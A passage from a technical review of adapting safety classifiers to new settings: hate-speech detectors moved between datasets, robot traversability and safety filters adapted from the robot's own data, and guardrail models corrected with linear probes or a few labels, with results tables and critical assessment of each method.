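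The classifier without adaptation was HateBERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained on abusive Reddit comments. For masked-word training, the researchers continued training HateBERT on unlabelled tweets from the target before training it on source labels. They also tested four methods that had worked well for product reviews. HATN and AAD use feature alignment. PBLM and PERL train a network to predict pivots from the rest of the text. Pivots are words that are common in both datasets and strongly associated with one of the source labels. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

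| Source → target | No adaptation | Masked-word | PBLM | PERL | HATN | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Waseem | 66.4 | 68.0 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 57.8 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Davidson → Waseem | 67.5 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 41.5 |
| Waseem → Davidson | 60.1 | 67.1 | 46.5 | 48.3 | 28.0 | 35.6 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 63.8 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
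| Davidson → HatEval | 51.3 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Average | 61.2 | 62.9 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 49.8 |

Masked-word training raised the average score by 1.7 points. Almost all of this came from the two moves to the Davidson dataset, where scores rose by 7.0 and 4.0 points. Across the other four moves, two scores fell and the average change was −0.1 points. In the move from Waseem to Davidson, masked-word training recovered 7 of the 34 points lost relative to a HateBERT classifier trained on Davidson's own labels, which scored 93.8.

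Whether adaptation helped depended on the choice of unlabelled text. When Bose and colleagues used source and target tweets together for the masked-word step, the average score fell to 61.0, slightly below the score without adaptation.

None of the other four methods beat the unadapted classifier on any pair. Alignment did worst on the moves between Waseem and Davidson, the two datasets whose shares of abuse differ most. To match the Waseem data, a classifier would have to flag 27% of Davidson's tweets, which would limit its macro-F1 there to at most 43. HATN scored 28.0 and AAD 35.6, so they also had trouble with the language itself. In a plot of AAD's features for the move from HatEval to Davidson, the two datasets had moved close together, but Davidson's abusive and harmless tweets were not separated in the same way as the HatEval classes.

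The pivots failed because many did not lean clearly towards the same class in both datasets. Bose and colleagues found that 51% did for the move from HatEval to Davidson, thanks to shared profanities. Only 19% did from Waseem to Davidson, because words that signalled abuse in the Waseem tweets often did not in Davidson's.

The comparison is unfair to the four methods, however, because none of them started from HateBERT. PERL and AAD started from ordinary BERT, and PBLM and HATN from older word vectors. When Bose and colleagues rebuilt PERL on HateBERT and let all its layers train, its average rose from 56.8 to 60.8, almost the same as with no adaptation. They did not repeat this for the alignment methods. The results therefore show that the ready-made alignment methods are a poor choice, but they exaggerate the harm done by the alignment step itself.

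HatEval is also a strange target, because a classifier trained on HatEval's own labels scored only 51.9 on its test set, lower than a classifier trained on Waseem. The small differences between methods in the two HatEval rows are therefore weak evidence about adaptation.

### Penalties for words that mark the source

Alignment changes thousands of internal features at once, and nobody can easily inspect the result. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, target individual words instead:

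1. Train a simple word-count classifier to tell source posts from target posts, and list the words that most strongly indicate the source.
2. Carry out masked-word training on the target posts, then start training the hate-speech classifier on source labels.
3. After each pass through the data, calculate how much each word contributes to the classifier's decisions. Select the influential words that are also on the list from step 1.
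4. During the next pass, add a penalty for relying on those words.

The loss is

L = classification loss + λ Σ φ(t)²,

where φ(t) is the contribution of word t and the sum covers the selected words. In the Waseem dataset, for example, the method selected words such as "football", "sports" and "commentary". Many of the sexist tweets there are about women who comment on sport, so a classifier can learn to treat football itself as a sign of hate. The penalty pushes it to use the rest of the sentence.

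The researchers used the HatEval, Waseem and Vidgen datasets. People wrote the Vidgen posts specifically for that dataset, while trying to fool a classifier. The table compares the best version of the penalty, used alone, with two other methods, again in macro-F1.

| Source → target | Masked-word only | AAD (alignment) | With word penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Vidgen | 56.6 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
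| Vidgen → HatEval | 66.2 | 53.9 | 66.4 |
| HatEval → Waseem | 70.0 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 50.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 |
| Vidgen → Waseem | 61.4 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| Waseem → Vidgen | 43.5 | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| Average | 58.1 | 55.2 | 60.5 |

The penalties helped on all six moves, and the gain was statistically significant on four. Penalising a fixed list of identity terms, such as "muslims" and "gay", in the same way raised the average to 59.9, but mostly because of a 9-point gain on one move, from Vidgen to Waseem. Using both lists raised the average to 60.6.

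AAD did better here than in the earlier comparison, and this time both classifiers started from ordinary BERT. It lost 2.9 points on average but gained 9.5 on the move from Waseem to Vidgen. It lost 13 in the reverse direction, where the difference in the share of hateful posts is the same, so that difference cannot be the only thing that determines whether alignment works.

Bose and colleagues still used some labelled target posts to choose settings and decide which version of each model to keep. A platform without any labels would have to make these choices another way and might not achieve the same gains.

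### Synthetic hate speech for the target

Sarwar and Murdock left the network unchanged and generated training data in the language of the target domain. Their method trains a tagger on hateful source tweets to mark offensive words and the names of groups. The tagger collects such words from unlabelled target posts and removes similar words from a large collection of ordinary complaints from Twitter, leaving templates that the collected words can fill. In the paper's deliberately harmless example, "Sundays" and "dull" are removed from "I hate Sundays – they are so dull", and words from the target turn it into "I hate bananas – they are so yucky".

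The program fills the 10,000 templates most similar to the target posts and labels the results as hateful. It uses another 10,000 templates, each with at most one gap, as harmless examples, on the assumption that hate speech needs both a group and an insult. This assumption leaves out hate that is only implied.

Sarwar and Murdock report that the method raised recall by as much as 278% on a collection of Facebook posts and tweets, many of which mix English and Hindi. With BERT, recall on this collection rose from 25% to 85%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 22% to 81%, because the classifier was now flagging most posts. F1 increased from 0.23 to 0.33, the same score a program would get by flagging every post, and AUROC stayed at 53%.

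The results on Stormfront posts are more convincing. BERT's recall stayed at 64% while false positives fell by about an eighth, and its AUROC rose from 76% to 79%. But when Bose and colleagues retested the method in 2022, it averaged 55.4 on their six moves, while masked-word training alone averaged 58.1. They found that many of the synthetic sentences made no sense.

### Later tests

De la Peña Sarracén, Litschko and colleagues (2023) found the same misleading gain when they used masked-word training across languages. *Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection* describes how they moved a classifier trained on English posts to six other languages. In the largest test, they adapted it on only 100 unlabelled posts per language. F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.67 in Turkish but fell from 0.81 to 0.67 in English. After adaptation, precision was about 50%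 in every language and recall was at least 89%. About half of the posts were abusive, so flagging every post would also have given an F1 of 0.67.

De la Peña Sarracén and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation favoured the abusive class and lowered precision. Results worsened even in English, so unfamiliar language cannot be the whole explanation. The masked-word step may have altered a network that had already learned to classify, so that its final layer no longer matched the features it received. Training on source labels after that step, or using UDALM's joint loss, would guard against this. A team could have noticed the problem without labels, because the adapted classifier flagged almost every post.

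More recent studies report better results when the unlabelled text closely matches the target. *IYKYK* (2025) adapted models on posts from extremist forums, which improved detection of radical content in most configurations. Macro-F1 rose by up to 5.2% when the model also learned to predict the writer's ideology. For hate speech, the effect depended on the forum. Text from Stormfront improved detection of hatred against immigrants, while text from forums for "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships) improved detection of misogyny.

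*cantnlp@DravidianLangTech 2026* (2026) reports a benefit from masked-word training in Tulu, a language of southern India whose speakers often mix languages and scripts online. The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa this way for two passes over Tulu social media comments before training it to recognise hopeful messages. Moderation classifiers face a similar difficulty with unfamiliar spelling, though this task is not moderation.

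A classifier can also label unlabelled posts itself and then train on those labels, but this can reinforce its mistakes. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) applies this method to implicit hate speech and tries to reduce that risk by dividing the posts into blocks. Models from successive rounds label the posts outside the block they trained on, and a vote among them filters out unreliable labels. Voting can remove random errors, but not errors that arise because all the models learned the same outdated definition of hate.

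Current guardrail models have received much less attention. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) tests masked-word training on text from large web crawls, but only with models from the BERT family. None of these studies repeats OpenAI's alignment experiment or the 2021 comparison on a large guardrail model. Such a model has trained on so much web text that it may already have learned a platform's slang, which would leave less to gain. Most large language models learn by predicting the next word, so the equivalent of masked-word training would be further next-word training on posts from the target platform. Doing this before the model learns to moderate would be safer than doing it afterwards, given that Granite Guardian stopped refusing harmful inputs altogether after fine-tuning on harmless data.

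## Adapting robot safety classifiers with the robot's own data

Like a text classifier, a robot can learn from unlabelled data, but it can also learn from the consequences of its actions. If its wheels slip or its bumper hits a log, it can use that outcome to label the picture its camera took a few seconds earlier. A robot can also learn from an auxiliary task that it solves on each new image, or from the classifier's own confidence. These signals need no human labels from the target setting, but most systems that use them still depend on people to drive the robot or label earlier data.

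### Labels from later experience

Depth sensors register tall grass as a solid obstacle, even when a walking robot could push through it. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, trained a terrain classifier on camera images instead, while a person drove a four-legged ANYmal robot around for a few minutes. The system makes its own labels:

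1. It divides each image into about 100 segments, and a pretrained vision network describes each segment with a list of numbers.
2. As the robot walks on, the system compares its velocity v with the commanded velocity v̄. The error is e = ½ ‖v̄ − v‖².
3. A sigmoid function σ converts the error into a score τ = σ(−k(e − e₀)), which is close to 1 where the robot moves as commanded and close to 0 where it struggles. The constants k and e₀ depend on the robot.
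4. The system projects the robot's footprints back into the earlier images and gives the segments beneath them this score.

Most segments never receive a footprint. The system assumes that they are impassable, but gives this assumption less weight if a segment resembles ground the robot has already crossed. If f is the classifier's predicted score, the loss is

L = Σ (f − τ)² over crossed segments + Σ (1 − c) f² over the others,

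where c runs from 0 for unfamiliar ground to 1 for familiar ground. Each update draws eight stored images at random and moves the classifier's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Frey and colleagues measured the benefit of local data by training classifiers in three places and testing each one in all three, using hand-labelled images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

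| Tested on | Trained on hillside | Trained in forest | Trained on grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 81.1 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Forest | 82.1 | 82.5 | 73.2 |
| Grassland | 82.1 | 75.8 | 78.2 |

Classifiers trained on the robot's own data from the same place averaged 80.6%, compared with 77.8% for those trained on data from elsewhere. The gain is small, and on grassland the hillside classifier beat the local one. But the recordings were all made on a single day in three places within a few kilometres of each other, so local data could be more useful when the season changes.

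A robot's own labels can also hide its classifier's errors. A simpler version of the classifier, trained with all uncrossed ground treated as impassable at full weight, matched the robot's labels 88.5% of the time but human labels only 67.9%. Weighting by familiarity raised agreement with the human labels to 73.1% and lowered agreement with the robot's labels to 86.5%, so using the robot's labels to choose between the two versions would have favored the worse one. Adjusting the threshold during training raised agreement with the human labels by about another 7 points.

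The classifier can also become too permissive. After two minutes of training on a gravel path in a park, the robot followed the path for hundreds of metres. When the researchers relaxed the settings for one run, it headed for patches of mud that looked similar, and a person had to steer it back. The researchers had already switched learning off, but with learning on, the robot might have crossed the mud at the commanded speed and labelled it as good ground, because the velocity error does not measure whether the operator wants it there.

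Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, extended the system to several cameras. In a seven-minute walk from a laboratory to a grass field, it learned to recognise floors, paving and grass as passable and closed glass doors as impassable. A method based on depth sensors had marked the doors as open. The test shows how quickly the classifier can adapt, but the evidence is example images, not accuracy figures.

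### An auxiliary task on each new image

Test-time training uses a task whose answers a computer can generate itself. In a common version, the program rotates each image by a random number of quarter turns, and the network has to work out how many. The safety classifier and the rotation task share most of their layers, and both train together in the source setting. In the target setting, the system updates the shared weights θ on each new image with

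θ ← θ − η ∇L_aux(θ),

where L_aux is the loss on the rotation task and η is a small step size. The safety classifier then judges the image with the updated weights. Masked-word training on a platform's posts relies on the same idea, although it usually takes place before anyone uses the classifier.

As with the platforms in SCL-Fish, the update helps the safety task only if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly similar directions. If they point in opposite directions, the robot gets better at the auxiliary task and worse at recognising danger. For example, if a camera points straight down at gravel, its images have no natural "up", so the rotation task is nearly impossible and repeated updates may damage features that the safety classifier needs. The robot cannot check whether an update helps or harms the safety task, because computing the safety gradient requires labels.

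The ANYmal system has a related auxiliary task, which estimates how familiar a segment is. A second network, which shares its hidden layers with the terrain classifier, compresses the segment's list of numbers and then reconstructs it. This network trains only on ground the robot has crossed, so a large reconstruction error indicates something new, such as a tree. Adding both the reconstruction task and the familiarity weights produced the gain from 67.9% to 73.1%, but the experiment does not show how much came from the shared layers. On grassland, reconstruction error alone classified 77.6% of the image area correctly, almost as much as the full system's 78.2%.

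### The classifier's own confidence

Entropy minimisation trains a classifier to give more confident answers on target data. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used a version called MEMO. It makes several altered copies of an image, for example by shifting it or changing its contrast, and averages the classifier's probabilities that the scene is safe. If the average is p, the update is

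H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), θ ← θ − η ∇H(θ).

The update pushes the classifier's average prediction across altered copies of an image away from 50%, towards the answer it already favours. Suppose a smear in an image makes the classifier give an unsafe scene a 60% chance of being safe, but the altered copies average 30%. The update pushes the classifier towards "unsafe" and may correct the error. If the smear misleads the classifier on most copies and the average is 70%, the same update makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

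Such errors can accumulate if the system keeps the new weights from one image to the next. Nearly all the images from a well-behaved robot show safe scenes, and a classifier can minimise its entropy on them by labelling everything safe. Restoring the original weights after each image would prevent this, but adaptation would then have to start again with every image.

Mao and colleagues applied MEMO to forecasts of a robot's future camera images. Their system uses a world model, a network trained to predict what the camera will show next. An encoder compresses recent images into short lists of numbers, a forecaster predicts later ones, and a decoder turns the predicted lists back into images. A safety evaluator then classifies the predicted scene as safe or unsafe. Forecasting errors grow over time, so the evaluator classifies images that are more distorted than those it was trained on.

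The researchers used three tasks. A simulated racing car had to stay on the track, and a simulated cart had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of vertical. In the third task, a Donkey Car (a small physical car with a camera) had to stay in the right-hand lane. For each task, the researchers hand-labelled 500 strongly distorted forecast images. The table gives results in per cent.

| | F1, distorted images | F1 after adaptation | Unsafe images called safe | Same, after adaptation |
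|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 63.9 | 81.7 | 52.8 | 7.1 |
| Cart pole | 67.2 | 76.5 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Donkey Car | 93.0 | 94.1 | 18.3 | 9.2 |

Adaptation was most useful for the racing car, where the evaluator had been missing over half of the unsafe scenes. The adapted evaluator still made many mistakes, mostly by calling safe scenes unsafe. If half of the test images were safe, its F1 of 81.7 would mean that it rejected about a quarter of the safe ones. On ordinary camera images, adaptation lowered F1 by 2.4 points for the racing car and by less than a point for the other two robots. On a mixture of ordinary and distorted forecasts for the cart, F1 rose from 91.1 to 96.6, but the share of unsafe images called safe stayed at about 10%.

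These results concern visual distortions that the world model introduced. Mao and colleagues distinguish them from unfamiliar trajectories, such as a kind of bend that the car has never driven through. MEMO was not designed to handle unfamiliar trajectories, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can.

### What the calibration guarantee assumes

Mao and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound the calibration error on unfamiliar trajectories. They sort held-out examples into groups by predicted chance of safety, then repeatedly draw random samples from each group and measure the gap between the average prediction and the share of examples that were actually safe. With α = 0.05, they choose a bound that should hold for at least 95% of these gaps. The average bound was about 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart and 0.06 for the Donkey Car. On test data, 96% to 99% of the gaps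 fell within the bounds.

As with the conformal thresholds for failure detectors, this guarantee no longer holds when the data change, for instance on a new track. It also assumes independent examples. Neighbouring frames of one drive are strongly related, so Mao and colleagues take examples from separate trajectories. The guarantee covers the average error within a group, not the prediction for each dangerous scene.

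Mao and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar trajectory will widen the intervals and so alert the robot. However, their method fixes the width for each group in advance. If the evaluator is wrongly confident about a new scene, the scene goes into a high-confidence group and receives that group's usual width. The bound also applies only to the calibrated predictor, so changing the evaluator's weights after calibration would require a new calibration, unless the first one had included the same adaptation procedure.

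### Changed dynamics

A filter can fail on a slippery floor even if the camera images look normal, because the robot no longer moves as the filter predicts. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a function encoder to estimate such changes from the robot's recent movements. It predicts the next state from the current state s and action a with

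next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a).

The functions gᵢ are neural networks that stay fixed after training. The system updates only the coefficients bᵢ, which it fits to recent transitions by least squares.

In an invented example, a robot moving at speed v receives a command a, and its next speed is b₁a + b₂v. On its usual floor, b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is 0.9. On a new floor, the robot coasts at a speed of 2 and slows to 1.9, so b₂ is now 0.95. It then accelerates from 1 with a = 1 and reaches 1.35, so b₁ is now 0.4. Full braking (a = −1) from a speed of 2 would have slowed the robot to 1.3 on the old floor, but the updated model predicts 1.5 on the new one, so the shield starts braking earlier.

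The control policy receives the coefficients as extra inputs, so it can also change its behaviour without retraining. If the robot is far from danger, the shield lets it act freely. Otherwise it samples several actions from the control policy, predicts the result of each and computes

predicted safety margin − 2LΓ,

where Γ is a bound on recent prediction errors and L limits how quickly the margin can change with the state. The shield chooses among the best actions with positive scores. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

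Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each. Gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests, which also had more obstacles. They report a better balance between task reward and safety violations than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameter values. Part of the improvement comes from a training objective that discourages risky actions, and the full method did better than that objective or the shield alone. It made episodes 5–45% slower to run.

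The accompanying theorem bounds the long-run rate of violations by δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the permitted rate of prediction failures, set at 2%, and ε depends on how often a safe action is available. If ε were 0.1, the bound would be 11.8%. But the theorem guarantees only that some ε between 0 and 1 exists, and at ε = 1 the bound is 100%. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

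The method also needs informative movements. If the robot in the example only coasted, its data would determine b₂ but not b₁, the coefficient that governs how well it can brake.

### A forbidden outcome chosen at run time

A user may change what counts as failure, and none of these updates can give the robot that information. For example, a robot may have to sweep sweets into one corner of a table today and keep them out of that corner tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) handles this kind of concept shift by letting the user specify the forbidden outcome with an image, which the filter takes as an extra input.

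The filter encodes the current scene and the forbidden image as z and z_c, then uses another network to extract the features relevant to failure. The safety margin is the negative similarity between the two sets of features, so it falls as the scene becomes more like the forbidden image. As in CrossSafe, a value function, V(z; z_c), estimates the smallest future margin. If the value for the proposed action is at or below a threshold, a safer control policy takes over.

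Training takes place inside a world model and uses random images from its dataset as the forbidden outcomes. The weights do not change when the user supplies a new image.

In a simulated driving task, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 94.2% across 50 forbidden images. A filter built for one fixed region scored 96.5% on that region. Without the network that extracts failure-related features, balanced accuracy fell to 75.5%, so similarity in the world model's raw representation was a poor measure of danger.

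On a real Franka arm, Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region of the table. When the forbidden region lay between two of these, only AnySafe detected the danger. AnySafe still needed human effort in advance, including 300 labelled trajectories for its similarity measure. They also limit their claim to forbidden images that the world model encountered in training. Their conformal threshold guarantees recall only for the similarity measure, and the value function can add errors.

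### Learning from few failures

A robot that avoids danger collects a biased dataset. If its classifier wrongly marks tall grass as impassable, the robot stays away and never discovers the mistake. If the classifier wrongly marks a ditch as safe, the robot may get the correct label only by falling in. A human driver can fix the first problem by driving the robot through the grass, but can't fix the second without risking the robot.

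The systems above deal with the shortage of unsafe examples in different ways. Frey and colleagues assume that unfamiliar ground is dangerous. Mao and colleagues chose simulators for two of their tasks because real datasets contain few safety violations, and sampled the training data so that safe and unsafe cases were equally common. AnySafe can learn to avoid an outcome that was harmless when the robot recorded it, such as sweets ending up in a particular corner. But none of these methods reveals an unexpected kind of failure in the target setting.

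Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, allow a small number of failures instead. In a source simulator, they train one control policy to walk or run and a protective one to stay upright. They also train a safety estimator to predict how safe the robot will be if it takes one more step with the first and then switches to the second. In the target setting, the estimator stays fixed, and the system adjusts only two thresholds:

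1. Start with the protective control policy in charge all the time.
2. Lower the safety score at which it takes over, one trial at a time, until the robot has an unsafe trial. Then go back one step.
3. Lower the score at which it hands control back, again until an unsafe trial.
4. Keep the thresholds that gave the best task performance.

This search allows at most two unsafe trials. Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back control prevent the robot from switching rapidly between the two policies.

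Yu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated legged robots. They moved three to a different physics simulator, added delays and changed properties such as the mass of a foot. The fourth had to climb steps with limited motor power after training on flat ground. The table compares the method's task reward with that of a control policy trained under varied conditions and that of a broader search for the thresholds.

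| Robot | Varied training only | Two-failure search | Broader search | Failures in broader search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 402 | 1,701 | 2,093 | 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 290 | 1,402 | 1,537 | 9.2 |
| Walker2D | 1,000 | 1,656 | 1,947 | 9.3 |
| A1 | 475 | 1,282 | 1,616 | 10.3 |

The broader search earned 10–26% more reward but caused an average of seven to ten failures. Two failures were enough to recover most of the performance, though even one fall could wreck an expensive real robot.

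The method assumes that the protective control policy will work in the new setting. In tests on three of the robots, this policy kept them safe for 75–100% of the maximum time, compared with 15–30% for the task control policy. A changed floor affects standing upright less than running. A robot arm holding a hot pan may have no equally dependable safe action, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold for other tasks.

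### New scenes and new bodies

Most of this evidence comes from the same robot in new scenes or with changed physics. Kwon and colleagues change a robot's mass and inertia, and Yu and colleagues change the mass of a torso or foot, but neither changes how the links and joints are arranged. A function encoder could learn how an arm with a longer forearm moves, but its shield would still need a safety margin that accounted for the arm's new shape.

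Labels from experience are especially hard to transfer between robots with different bodies. *FLINT* (2026) gives the example of a heavy robot that labels a bush as passable because it can crush the bush. A smaller robot that inherits the label may get stuck. This is concept shift again, so either the smaller robot has to collect its own labels or the classifier needs a description of the robot's body as an input.

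Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, come closest to a direct test. Their system learns to assess terrain from the robot's motion sensors, instead of using a hand-made velocity score, and trains an image classifier on those assessments. They collected about 50,000 images with two robots on 11 kinds of outdoor terrain, and report that the learned representation supports transfer between robots that move in different ways. This is encouraging for terrain classifiers, but two robots are too few to show which differences between robot bodies the method can handle.

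The evidence is weaker still for robot arms. CrossSafe reduced collisions on some unseen robots without adaptation, but the paper did not test whether data from the new robot would improve the filter. None of the adaptation studies here updates a learned collision filter on an arm with a different structure, either in simulation or on real hardware.

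## Adapting with a few labels or a written content policy

A team cannot learn from unlabelled data that the new setting has different rules, so someone has to supply the rules through labelled examples or a written content policy. A written policy can replace most of the training labels, but the team still needs labelled cases to check whether the classifier applies the rules correctly.

### Four ways to change a classifier

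| Option | What it needs from the target setting | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the weights | Labelled cases, often thousands | The whole classifier, including its verdicts on familiar cases |
| Training a small layer on top | Labelled cases and access to internal features | How the features become a score |
| Correcting outputs | Labelled cases and access to scores or internal features | Individual verdicts |
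| Giving the model the rules as text | A written content policy, and labelled cases for testing | The input |

Fine-tuning is the most flexible option because the network can learn to extract features it didn't extract before. But fine-tuning can also destroy abilities the classifier already had, as happened to Granite Guardian. Adding a small layer or a correction step leaves the original network intact, but the addition can only use information the network already extracts. Changes to the rules in the prompt take effect immediately if the model has learned to follow written rules.

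### How far 100 labelled cases go

Suppose a team has 100 labelled harmful messages from its own platform, and the classifier catches 80 of them. The estimated recall is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the margin from 8 points to 4 would require about 400 labelled harmful messages.

The team can't test the classifier on the same messages it used for training. If it trains on half of the 100, the margin of error on the other half grows to 11 points. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. Suppose an adapted classifier catches 85 of the 100 messages, including eight that the old one missed, but misses three that the old one caught. If the two classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time.

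Random sampling is a slow way to find rare harmful messages. Labelling only high-scoring messages would be quicker, but would leave out most of the harmful messages the classifier misses, so the classifier's recall would look too high.

### Correcting verdicts from internal features

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, describe a way to correct a guardrail model's verdicts without changing the model. Their method, RCV, has four steps:

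1. The guardrail labels a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe. RCV copies the 4,096 or 5,120 numbers in the guardrail's final internal state.
2. RCV sends these numbers to one of two linear probes. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other handles "unsafe" ones.
3. The probe estimates the probability that the verdict conflicts with the company's content policy. A calibration step, fitted on separate labelled cases, makes the estimates match the observed error rates.
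4. If the probability is above 50%, RCV reverses the verdict.

The method uses a separate probe for each verdict because a sign of harm makes a "safe" verdict more likely to be wrong but an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right. A single linear probe has only one weight for each feature, so it can't represent both effects. Using separate probes improved agreement with the content policy in all 60 paired comparisons.

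Predicting that a "safe" verdict is wrong is the same as predicting that the reply is unsafe, so RCV is equivalent to a pair of new linear classifiers on top of the old network. A single classifier trained directly on the company's labels would avoid the problem of opposite meanings, but Sandoval and Topcu do not test this simpler alternative.

The tests of RCV covered three guardrails and two datasets of prompts and replies. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled every item according to a written content policy, and these labels served as the correct answers. In the table, "missed harm caught" is the share of the unsafe replies the original guardrail passed that RCV caught. The last column gives the same measure for probes that received only the guardrail's own score. All figures are percentages.

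| Dataset and guardrail | Agreement with content policy | Missed harm caught | False-positive rate | Missed harm caught, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 70.3 | 4.9 → 8.0 | 22.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 → 6.7 | 5.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0 | 80.6 | 1.8 → 8.8 | 69.9 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 34.6 | 4.1 → 2.6 | 9.9 |
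| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 29.1 | 3.8 → 2.6 | 3.1 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3 | 54.6 | 0.5 → 2.8 | 44.5 |

Agreement rose in all six combinations. RCV caught the largest share of missed harm, 81%, for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, but with almost five times as many false positives. If a product had 10,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, RCV with the same probes and error rates would block about 690 more harmless replies and catch at most 81 more harmful ones. In each of the three combinations where the false-positive rate fell, RCV caught less than 40% of the missed harm.

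The score-only results help distinguish misses caused by a badly placed threshold from misses caused by information missing from the guardrail's score. A probe that receives only that score can do little more than move the threshold. For Beaver, the score-only probe caught most of what the full method caught, so Beaver's original threshold was probably too high for this content policy. For Llama Guard and WildGuard, most of the extra catches depended on the internal features.

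RCV also helped when the rules themselves differed. The content policy counted a reply as a violation if the assistant agreed to help with a harmful request, even if the reply itself contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard and Beaver had not learned this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall for such cases was about 12 points lower than for the rules they had learned. RCV raised it to within 1.8 points of each guardrail's original recall on the learned rules. On WildGuardMix, RCV also improved recall on the new rule, but a gap remained.

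The probes learn the labeller's mistakes along with its rules. The labeller, GPT-5-Nano, agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92–93% of items. When Sandoval and Topcu scored against those human labels instead, RCV raised agreement in four combinations of classifier and dataset and lowered it in two. The largest fall was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on many of these items, which probably inflated its score before RCV.

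This first round of adaptation used many labels. The training and calibration sets made up 80% of each dataset, or about 9,400 to 13,100 items. A language model can label that many cheaply, but a team that relied on human experts could not easily repeat the experiment. The method also needs access to the guardrail's internal state, which most commercial services do not provide.

### Repairs within a label budget

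RCV uses far fewer new labels when the traffic changes later. Sandoval and Topcu simulated such changes by adding categories of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, to the traffic of a Llama Guard deployment. The probes' training data did not include these categories. They tested ten categories, with ten runs for each.

After an alarm, RCV obtains 300 labels, updates the probes with them, and tests the new probes on another 300 labelled cases. The update passes if recall has fallen by no more than 5 points from its level before the change and the false-positive rate has risen by no more than 5 points. If it fails, RCV obtains 300 more training labels, up to a total of 1,200. The procedure calls for fine-tuning the guardrail itself only after four failures.

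Of the 100 episodes, 79 ended with an accepted update, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for the test. Many of these episodes may have needed little repair, though. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 and fell in 8, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Median recall across the successful episodes was already 79% before the update. The paper gives the recall required to pass for only one episode, where it was 76%.

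Extra labels made little difference. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the limit on labels and used all they had, up to 3,720 cases, 87 episodes passed. In the 13 that still failed, the median change in recall between the first 300 labels and the last was zero. This could mean that the frozen network did not extract the information the probes needed.

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the guardrail for one of these 13 episodes, using 480 labelled cases. On its own, the guardrail's recall rose from 76% to 83%, but its false-positive rate rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. Adding refitted probes lowered the false-positive rate to 3.1% and recall to 79%.

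The fine-tuning was unnecessary. The final test had 300 cases, of which only 47 were unsafe, and the original guardrail with updated probes caught 35 of those, one short of the pass mark. The 95% interval for its recall was 61% to 85%. On a larger test with 573 unsafe cases, the same system scored 78% and passed. A team that fine-tunes whenever a classifier narrowly fails a small test will therefore sometimes change a working classifier because of chance.

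### Reinforcement learning from a few hundred labels

The number of labels a team needs for fine-tuning may depend on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer to each example. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim that reinforcement learning needs 10 to 100 times fewer examples than supervised fine-tuning. They tested it on three of Meta's own moderation tasks.

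In their method, the model receives a post together with the content policy and writes several attempts, each with a passage of reasoning and a verdict. A reward Rᵢ measures how good attempt i is, and training makes the attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

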